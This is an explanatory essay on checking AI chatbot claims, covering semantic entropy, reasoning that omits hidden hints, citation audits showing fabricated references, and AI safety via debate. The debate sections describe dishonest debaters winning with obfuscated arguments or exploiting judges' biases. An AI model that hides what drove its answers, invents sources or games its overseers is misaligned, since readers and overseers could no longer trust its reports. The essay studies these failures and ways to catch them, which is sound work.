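Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times, in separate conversations, and comparing the answers. Saadat and Nemzer describe an early version by Wang and colleagues (2022), in which a program takes the most common answer. This improved accuracy on mathematics and commonsense questions, presumably because correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

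Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A program first groups answers that imply each other, so "10 May" and "the tenth of May" count as one answer. It then calculates:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, or the probability the model assigns to that group. If all the answers agree, H is 0. If eight of ten agree and the other two share a different meaning, H is 0.50. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would give 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

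Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, tested semantic entropy on several models and sets of questions. On average, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 69 percent for a simpler measure that treated differently worded answers as different answers.

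Semantic entropy detects wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a falsehood that the model repeats every time. For example, a model that had learned the outdated press figure for the rise in San Francisco's rents might answer "7 percent" in ten conversations out of ten, which would give an entropy of 0.

High entropy is also hard to interpret in a dispute. If a model sometimes says rent control makes cities less affordable and sometimes says it doesn't, it may be inventing answers, or it may be repeating different sides of a real disagreement. The measure works better for "What figure did the study report?" than for "Is rent control a good policy?"

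### Reasons supplied afterwards

The reasons a model gives for a claim may not describe what led it to make the claim. An explanation written after an answer cannot have produced that answer, although it may accurately describe how the model reached it.

Even the reasoning a model writes before its answer can leave out what influenced that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models questions that came with a hint about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time.

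Giving reasons can also make a model less likely to change its answer, even when the reasons are bad. When Huang and Zhang added a model's own rationale to its verdict, the verdict became slightly more resistant to a contrary opinion. Filler text of the same length, with a claim of careful thought but no argument, had much of the same effect. A model's keeping its answer after explaining it therefore does not show that the explanation is sound.

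Whether a model learned a claim from the source it cites usually matters little for checking if the claim is true. If a model learned the 15 percent figure from a newspaper but cites the study by Diamond and colleagues, it has misdescribed where the figure came from. A reader can still open the study and test the claim. Similarly, the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who produced it or why.

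How a model actually reached its claim matters more for judging the model. If it reached a conclusion because of a user's stated politics and then listed economic reasons, those reasons might all be accurate, but the user would be wrong to expect the same conclusion for someone with other politics, or to trust the model's next claim because it gave good reasons for this one. How the model reached its claim also matters when the claim rests entirely on the model's own access to information. A user has reason to believe the time it gives for Tokyo only if it checked a clock, and "I searched and found nothing" is evidence only if it ran the search.

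### A procedure for readers

1. Copy out the claim and the model's first answer before challenging it. ChatGPT 3.5 switched back and forth under repetition in the Arizona study, so the latest reply is not necessarily the best.
2. Ask for a source and for the passage that states the claim. Models can change their answers under pressure, as GPT-5.2 did 78 times in Saadat and Nemzer's test, but the document stays the same. If no source comes, treat the claim as unsupported, not as false.
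3. Ask for the steps from the source to the conclusion, and check each one. Do not count the explanation as evidence just because the model sticks to it, since filler text steadied answers too.
4. Put any doubt as a neutral question or as specific evidence, and let the model reply at length. "You are wrong!" cost Claude Sonnet 4.5 93 right answers, whereas Qwen3-4B corrected far more errors when it had room to work.
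5. Ask the factual question again in several new conversations, without including the earlier answer. Different answers are a warning, as the semantic entropy results show. Matching answers still need an outside check, because a model can repeat the same falsehood every time.
6. If the model changes its answer, ask what new fact or corrected step justifies the change, and check that. If there is none, do not adopt the new answer on the model's word. In the worked example, the first answer was twice as likely to be right.

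## Whether the cited source bears the claim out

When a user asks a model for a source, the model may link to a page that does not exist, a page about something else, or a good study that supports only part of the claim. A claim is called attributed if a source states it, even if the claim is false.

### Attribution and how people test it

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a formal definition, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A claim s, understood as of a time t, meets the definition under two conditions:

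1. Along with the claim, the system supplies P, one or more passages from some collection of documents.
2. A generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

A claim's truth can depend on when it is made. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true today but was false in 2010. As in decomposition, a claim may also need context from earlier turns. For example, "He was 25 years old" can mean that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Raters therefore decide whether they can interpret a statement before they compare it with the source.

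A source can support a claim without stating it word for word. A paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release supports the claim about his age. Other inferences are harder to judge, such as whether a page that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the cinema versions.

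Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the quality of the source and the truth of the claim from their test, so a model passes if it repeats Brookings's mistaken 19 percent figure and cites the summary. A model that gives no source fails the first condition even if its claim is true, such as that San Francisco began capping rent increases in 1979.

### Six questions about a citation

AIS doesn't cover everything a reader needs to know before relying on a cited claim. Suppose a user asks a model for a source for "rent control cut the rental housing supply by 15 percent, so it makes cities less affordable", and the model links to the 2019 article by Diamond and colleagues.

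| Question | Answer for the rent-control claim |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes. The *American Economic Review* published it. |
| Can the reader open it? | Yes, at least the abstract and the authors' slides. |
| Does it state the claim? | Roughly. The abstract gives a 15 percent reduction, and the text describes higher citywide rents as likely. |
| Does it do so with the same scope and strength? | No. The figure covers small, older buildings in one city, and the model dropped "likely". |
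| Is it reliable? | Largely. The comparison of buildings is careful, but the margin of error is wide and the rise in citywide rents is an inference. |
| Does it represent the evidence as a whole? | No. It is one study of one city, and the claim is about cities in general. |

The citation first fails on scope and strength, which the model could fix by narrowing the claim to "In small San Francisco buildings that came under rent control in 1994, the number of renters fell by about 15 percent." To fix the last failure, the model would have to cite other research, such as CMHC's review, or drop the general conclusion, because rewording the first half of the sentence wouldn't help.

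The later questions usually take more work. A program can test almost instantly whether a link opens, and a careful reader can compare a claim with a short page in minutes. Judging a source's reliability takes some knowledge of the field. A reader also has to know about sources the model left out to judge whether the cited one represents the evidence.

Models, like readers, can't open every source. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by an expert who works with the evaluation company Forum AI, points out that several major news organisations block AI companies' programs from their pages. A model that searches for political news then has to choose from what remains. The article mentions an answer in which Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, on the question "What form of government does the United States have?" The newspaper may well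 describe American government correctly, but few readers would trust it on a disputed point. The rules of evidence that the parties adopt determine which sources they should admit.

Reliable sources can still give a lopsided picture. In a test described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99 percent of the sources cited by search-enabled models were generally credible, according to ratings from the company NewsGuard. But the mix of outlets leaned to the political left, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact appeared most often. A reader who checked the links one at a time would not notice this lean, which may partly reflect who publishes fact-checks. It does not show that any verdict was wrong.

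### How programs attach and test sources

The strictest technique makes the model quote, and has a program check the words. GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, is the best-known early example. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe how it works:

1. A program sends the user's question to Google Search and puts text from the results into the model's input.
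2. The model writes an answer, the title of a document and a quotation from it.
3. While the model writes the quotation, the program permits only words that appear in that order in the document.
4. The model repeats this to produce many candidates, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, selects one.

The answer comes before the quotation, so the probability of the whole output is the product of two steps:

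P(answer, quote | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quote | answer, question, documents)

The model has access to the documents in both steps, but it writes the answer first and then picks a quotation to fit it.

Human raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of 115 short factual questions and 67 percent of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Human-written answers with passages from Wikipedia scored 83.5 percent on the factual questions. When the system declined to answer the 30 percent of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its scores rose to about 90 and 80 percent.

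An accurate quotation can still fail to support a claim. Menick and colleagues also tested a version of the model that had seen a few examples but had no special training. The program guaranteed that its quotations were verbatim, yet only 20.7 percent of its answers to the explanation questions passed. Even the full system did not improve on TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out falsehoods, because raters could call an answer supported if a document about a fictional world backed it up. The raters and the second model also saw only the quotation and the source's title, so they could not have noticed a qualification in the next paragraph. Researchers also use program-checked quotations when two models debate before a judge.

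Most chatbots with web search use a looser method, reading retrieved pages and inserting links as they write. LaMDA, an early Google system, gave only a web address, so readers had to find the relevant passage themselves, while OpenAI's WebGPT linked its claims to quotations. This method doesn't prevent a sentence from claiming more than the linked page supports. It can also be unclear whether a link after two statements is meant to support both or only the second. A model without a search tool may put together a reference from familiar names, journals and title words, and the cited work may not exist.

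Other programs look for sources after the model has finished writing. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) mentions one such method, RARR (Gao et al., 2022), which retrieves evidence and then edits the text to agree with it and cite it. This works on text from any model and can correct errors. The danger is that a search for a claim tends to find pages that repeat it. A search for "rent control cut supply by 15 percent" would turn up press reports with the same figure but might miss CMHC's review.

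Menick and colleagues' tests allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. When a program matched the untrained model's finished answers to the most similar sentences in the search results, 42.1 percent passed, twice the rate for quotations the model chose itself. But the program picked from eight drafts, which may explain part of its advantage.

An entailment test is a program that classifies whether a claim follows from a passage, conflicts with it, or does neither. The program is usually a language model, often trained on pairs that people have labelled. It can screen thousands of citations, as Walden and colleagues' program did on Wikipedia. It may go wrong where the inference needs arithmetic or background knowledge, as with the three films, or where the claim and the passage differ by one small word such as "likely". It also checks the claim only against the passage it receives, so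 it will miss a footnote elsewhere in the paper that limits the result to small buildings.

Together, these techniques can help with the first four questions, but they don't show whether the source is reliable or whether the model left out better evidence.

### Audits of search tools and news answers

Liu and colleagues carried out an early audit based on AIS. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four search tools that wrote answers with links, and 34 annotators compared the sentences with the cited pages. The researchers calculated two scores:

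citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it but no single one does. The annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed from 1 to 5.

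| Tool | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

On average, 51.5 percent of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5 percent of citations supported their sentence. The annotators did not check whether sentences were true, so those without full support were not necessarily false. The tools did worse on open-ended questions. On essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, the two figures were 44.3 and 67.8 percent, compared with 58.5 and 76.1 percent on Google queries that a Wikipedia passage could answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tools write unsupported sentences when no page answers a question directly. If so, disputes would be especially hard for them.

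"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" reports a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and helpfulness, and concludes that answers which seem more helpful often have worse citations. The same correlation can be calculated from the four rows of the paper's table, so it compares four products, all now out of date, rather than individual answers. The paper's explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat copied more closely from its sources, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered.

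Public broadcasters later ran a larger study of how assistants answer questions about the news. Participants from 22 organisations evaluated the answers in June and July 2025, according to the toolkit that the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, published with the study. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the study covered 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU (2025) reports that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, according to DW.

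The 31 percent sourcing figure includes answers with no attribution, so it isn't the share of links that failed to support the text. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want assistants to credit them and send them readers. The assistants had improved, however. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC.

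### Audits of references

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues gave five chatbots 50 prompts each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, for an audit published in *BMJ Open* in 2026. Two experts in each field rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers also scored the references for accuracy and completeness. The median completeness score was 40 percent, and the middle half of scores fell between 20 and 67 percent. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references.

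The experts judged half of all answers problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* adds that open-ended prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The researchers had written the prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The models were also old, and PsyPost lists a November 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 among those tested. AI companies often make this kind of objection. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reported errors by Gemini, Google replied that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and that Gemini's website debunked the same claims.

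Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, published in August 2026, reports fabrication rates ranging from 18.2 to 50.0 percent of references for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0 to 58.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves readers without a source to check.

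In another audit from August 2026, Just Facts, a research and education institute in the United States, put 100 multiple-choice questions about politics to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude and asked for the web address of each source. *Artificial Ignorance* (2026), an account in Issues & Insights by the institute's president, James Agresti, reports that only 46 percent of the 419 links were valid.

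| What Just Facts found | Links | Question at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The page does not exist | 104 | Existence |
| The page does not answer the question | 77 | Whether it states the claim |
| The page is unrelated to the subject | 18 | Whether it states the claim |
| The page states the opposite of the chatbot's answer | 15 | Whether it states the claim |
| The page is false | 13 | Reliability |
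| None of these problems | 192 | |

Of the 104 missing pages, 86 did not appear in the Internet Archive or on Google, so the chatbots had probably made them up. Anyone can verify that part of the result. The other 123 rejections depend on the institute's judgment, but few depend on its view of what is true. Accepting the 13 pages it called false would raise the valid share only to 49 percent.

Just Facts strengthened the study by writing its plan in advance, using new accounts, and publishing the questions, replies and classifications. But it also wrote the answer key, took many questions from its own educational material, and chose the reviewers whose praise it quotes. Issues & Insights is an opinion site that asks for donations and promises to tell the truth "even if it means being targeted by the left". The published scores correspond to whole numbers of questions only if 67 of the 100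 questions targeted falsehoods from the left and 33 targeted falsehoods from the right. These concerns matter more for the study's conclusions about political bias than for its count of dead links.

The test's format may have made the links worse. Just Facts gave the chatbots all the questions in one spreadsheet, and Gemini eventually replied that it could not see the file's contents. A chatbot that answers 100 questions at once may not search for each of them, so someone who asks a single question could get better links.

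The chatbots answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly, or 81.5 percent, far above the share of valid links. *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the accuracy of a chatbot's references to measure how much misinformation it contains. In the Just Facts study, however, Claude gave the fewest wrong answers, though only 44 percent of its links were valid. ChatGPT had the highest share of valid links, at 57 percent, but gave slightly more wrong answers. Four chatbots are too few to refute the proposal, but a bad link is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

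### Do citations make answers more trustworthy?

Citations could help by making answers more accurate or by letting readers find the errors. The evidence for the first is mixed. GopherCite's quotations did not make it more truthful on TruthfulQA. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports a NewsGuard test in which the rate of false information in answers about the news rose from 18 to 35 percent in a year, while chatbots added web search and began to cite sources. But the chatbots had also stopped declining questions, which would by itself lead to more false answers.

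A fair comparison also has to include what people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines when someone asked about a false narrative. But the criteria differed. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

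Forum AI reached a gloomier conclusion in May 2026 after testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes what the company called one of its sharpest findings, that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

There are reasons to be cautious about the study. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes its 12,542 responses as "expert-judged", but the newspaper reports that the company graded them with its own AI model, built with experts' help. Forum AI says that its AI judges agree with expert consensus about 90 percent of the time, according to AI Directory. The company also sells evaluations of AI systems for a monthly fee, according to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), so alarming results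 help its business. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data.

Answer length could also explain the finding. Suppose every claim has a 3 percent chance of being wrong and errors are independent. An answer with 5 claims then has a 14 percent chance of containing an error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 60 percent chance. The longer answer would probably also have more citations and look more professional, even though each of its claims is just as reliable. To rule this out, Forum AI would have to compare errors per claim, or compare answers of similar length.

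A citation can overstate its source even when the source exists and contains the cited number. Forum AI found that 90 percent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36 percent contained a factual error. Anchor Change wrote in a subtitle that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time". The study does not support that claim, because the 90 percent also includes answers that failed on bias or choice of sources.

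Readers can find such errors only if they open the source, and these audits do not measure how often they do. Liu and colleagues warn that users may not bother, especially when an answer sounds confident, but they did not test this. Their annotators opened the pages as part of their job and took about four minutes per answer. In a poll that Anchor Change reports, 59 percent of voters who already used AI for political information said they trusted the answers, but that figure does not show whether they had followed the links. Researchers could give people the same answer with sound links, broken links or none, and record what they clicked and what they came to believe.

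Quotations may help readers who would not open a link. If the answer quoted the sentence from Diamond and colleagues' abstract beside the model's claim, a reader could notice that the claim omits the word "treated". They would still have to open the paper to learn which landlords "treated" refers to.

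## Having two models argue before a judge

A reader who has no time to check the sources could leave that to a second model that has an incentive to find errors. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. The judge usually knows less than the debaters. In cross-examination, the model that asks the questions also acts as the judge.

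### The proposal and its premise

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, but people cannot reliably rate an answer that is too complicated for them to check. In the debate game, two models take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's false statements.

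The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A debater that lies must often support the lie with further false statements, and its opponent needs to refute only one of them. If that is true, training models on wins and losses should make them more honest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon asked whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

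Debate could also save the judge a lot of work. If a debate has six statements and ten options for each, a million exchanges are possible, but the judge reads only one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a debate eventually narrows to a single claim that is easy to verify.

Irving and colleagues compare debate between models to a result in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears one side can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class. It includes questions such as who can force a win in a game of limited length. The comparison also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

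The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debaters, competing to convince it, chose the pixels. The debaters could only reveal real pixels, so the judge didn't have to check whether the evidence was true, as it would if they were making claims about rent control.

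### One debate, turn by turn

Many experiments give the debaters a text that the judge cannot see. The debaters may quote from it, and a program marks a quotation as verified if the words appear in the text. As with GopherCite, this proves that the quotation is genuine but not that it supports the claim.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-turn format for debates about detective stories that the judge has not read. The table applies this format to an invented debate about rent control and adds verified quotations. The hidden text is the study by Diamond and colleagues, and the question is how much San Francisco's 1994 law cut the city's rental supply. Model A has to argue for 15 percent and model B for 6 to 7 percent.

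| Turn | What the format allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A presents helpful facts without arguing | Economists followed the buildings for two decades. Landlords "reduce rental housing supplies by 15%" (verified). |
| 2 | B presents helpful facts without arguing | The city had controlled rents in large buildings since 1979. The 1994 law added small ones, which held about 44 percent of the rental stock. |
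| 3 | A argues for its answer | The abstract gives one figure for the fall in supply, and it is 15 percent. |
| 4 | B argues for its answer | A left out the start of the sentence, "Landlords treated by rent control" (verified). The 15 percent applies only to them, and 15 percent of 44 percent is between 6 and 7 percent. |
| 5 | A replies, without new evidence | Large buildings were under rent control too, so every landlord was "treated". |
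| 6 | B replies, without new evidence | Large buildings had been under rent control since 1979, so the 1994 law changed nothing for them. |

A's quotation was accurate but misleading, and the judge learned this only because B had read the whole sentence. To keep its answer, A then had to make a further false claim, which B refuted with a date from turn 2. A judge who knows nothing about housing can follow B's reply and do the multiplication. But if B had overlooked the word "treated", the verified mark would have helped A.

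Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is right about half the time. Consultancy resembles a conversation with a chatbot that has already taken a side. If A had been the only adviser, the judge would have seen the verified 15 percent figure but would have had to think to ask which landlords it covered.

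### When debate helped in earlier experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people with limited access to a text answer reading-comprehension questions about it. When Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters the full text and hid it from the judge, debate worked better than consultancy.

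Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers had optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in these debates reached up to 88 percent accuracy. When a model argued alone, judges made more errors if it was more persuasive, but in a debate the side with the right answer becomes more persuasive too.

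Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks without a hidden text. On these, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than without it, and debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reached a similar conclusion in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

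Debate therefore seems to work best when the debaters know something the judge does not and the judge can still follow the argument. These experiments favour debate because hiding the text from the judge guarantees the first condition.

### Judges with strong opinions

People who judge a political dispute usually have an opinion already. Rahman and colleagues studied such judges using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. From 650 candidates they chose 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim before and after a debate or a consultancy session. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with reference sources to cite. Judges could ask questions in each of three rounds. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each kind.

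| Judges | Procedure | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |

The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 percent for mainstream judges and 4.7 percent for sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy at the end. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The lead was larger among mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. A direct test of whether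 prior beliefs changed debate's advantage was not significant either (p = 0.13).

Debate protected mainstream judges' correct beliefs better than consultancy did. These judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancy sessions. When a consultant argued against a correct verdict, mainstream judges kept that verdict 39.5 percent of the time, while sceptics kept it 60.9 percent.

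How well consultancy works depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. The paper's figures imply that judges reached the right verdict in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant defended the truth, and in 37 percent when it defended a falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to other consultants, one that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would lead to more correct verdicts than debate did. A good chatbot might well be right that often on ordinary factual questions. Debate is more useful when the chatbot is wrong, but users rarely know in advance when it will be wrong.

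### Do people gain more than model judges?

Carro and colleagues studied less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them over three rounds. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The five experiments produced 507 human judgments. The table gives the main results, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

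| Condition | Sample | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate, with majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1 | 62.5 | .028 |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8 | 65.3 | .028 |

In the debate condition, 19 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 moved the other way. In consultancy, the adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. Sixteen people improved and 18 got worse, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

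The samples are small, and the debate group started unusually low. A 95 percent interval for its final score runs from about 47 to 67 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Another 232 people read debates the same way before discussing them with others. Their gains were smaller, and neither of the two groups' gains was significant. Across all 324 people, scores rose from 48 to 59 percent, so the benefit is probably closer to 10 points than 16.

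The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had already taken part, so the voting results are not an independent confirmation. Weighting votes by confidence produced 47 correct groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority, so the evidence for weighting is a difference of two groups. Accuracy barely changed among people who discussed the debate, falling from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

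Model judges mostly gained little accuracy from debate or lost some. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent (p = .044), but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (p = .068), and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent (p < .01). When the researchers instructed models to start with a true or false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points from debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed overall.

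Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the models acting as judges already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn than people did and more correct answers that a debate could overturn. But no domain expert checked the 100 pairs of statements, and if some answers in the key are wrong, the accuracy figures are slightly off for both models and people.

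### Debate inside an automatic checker

Debate can also take over the labelling step in automatic claim checking. In He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, the system is called DebateCV. It works as follows:

1. Two debaters receive a claim and the same set of evidence. One must support the claim and the other must refute it.
2. After each round, a third model, the moderator, summarises the arguments and decides whether they have stopped changing.
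3. When the debate ends, the moderator chooses between "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence", and explains its choice.

One test claim was that Daniel Andrews, premier of the Australian state of Victoria, had sold water rights to China. A single model inferred from his general policy that the claim was false. In the debate, one side cited Chinese ownership of water rights and the other cited the premier's promotion of business ties. The moderator found that neither side had evidence of a sale and correctly chose "not enough evidence".

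The researchers tested DebateCV on 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. With the fact-checkers' own evidence, it got 83.4 percent right, compared with 80.4 percent for a single trained checker, a difference of 15 claims. With evidence from an automatic search, the scores were 72.0 and 70.2 percent, a difference of 9 claims.

Some of that gain may not come from debate. The single checker was a small Llama model. DebateCV used the same model as its moderator but added debaters that ran on GPT-4o mini, which may have contributed its own knowledge. When the researchers used GPT-4o without special training and gave it the fact-checkers' evidence, a debate scored 75.8 percent, two models working together scored 75.2, and one model alone scored 64.2. The extra round of analysis may therefore matter more than the opposition between the models.

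Training mattered more than debate. An untrained Llama moderator scored only 68.6 percent and wrongly chose "conflicting evidence" at a rate of 26.2 percent, which training reduced to 1.5 percent. The trained system also got 65.0 percent right without any evidence, which suggests that it partly learned which kinds of claims tend to be false.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent can expose a false step only after finding it. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that researchers at OpenAI worked on this kind of problem in late 2019, looking for ways to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate.

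Suppose a debater presents a 100-step calculation of how rent control changed rents across a city. One step is wrong, but they all look plausible and neither debater knows which one it is. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the result but cannot show the judge where the mistake is. The judge cannot accept "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument.

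Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, divides its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that step. The estimator does not have to find the flaw. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that they are all right is:

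0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is either has no good way to challenge the estimates, so the argument counts as weak.

The method works only if small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion, and in the example they do. If the estimator gives each step 99.9 percent instead, the result is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, and the same argument looks strong. Few judges could tell a 99 percent step from a 99.9 percent one. An argument with several independent lines of evidence is less sensitive to such differences, but many economic models are long chains of assumptions. Carro and colleagues class the proposal as theoretical work on debate, so it is still unclear how well it works in practice.

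### Judges whose mistakes a debater can use

A judge's random mistakes sometimes reward the wrong debater, but they don't consistently reward any particular trick. If a judge reliably prefers confident or technical language, though, training can teach a model to exploit that preference, which is called judge hacking. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk.

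Liu and colleagues tested how susceptible people are to persuasive tactics, using debates about four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or heavy emphasis on early information, without changing the facts of the story. They did this equally often for the true side and the false side. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it (p = .002, 95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

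The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already changed at least one model's verdict. They also told the models to use these techniques, so the study doesn't show how often a model would learn them on its own. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other participants.

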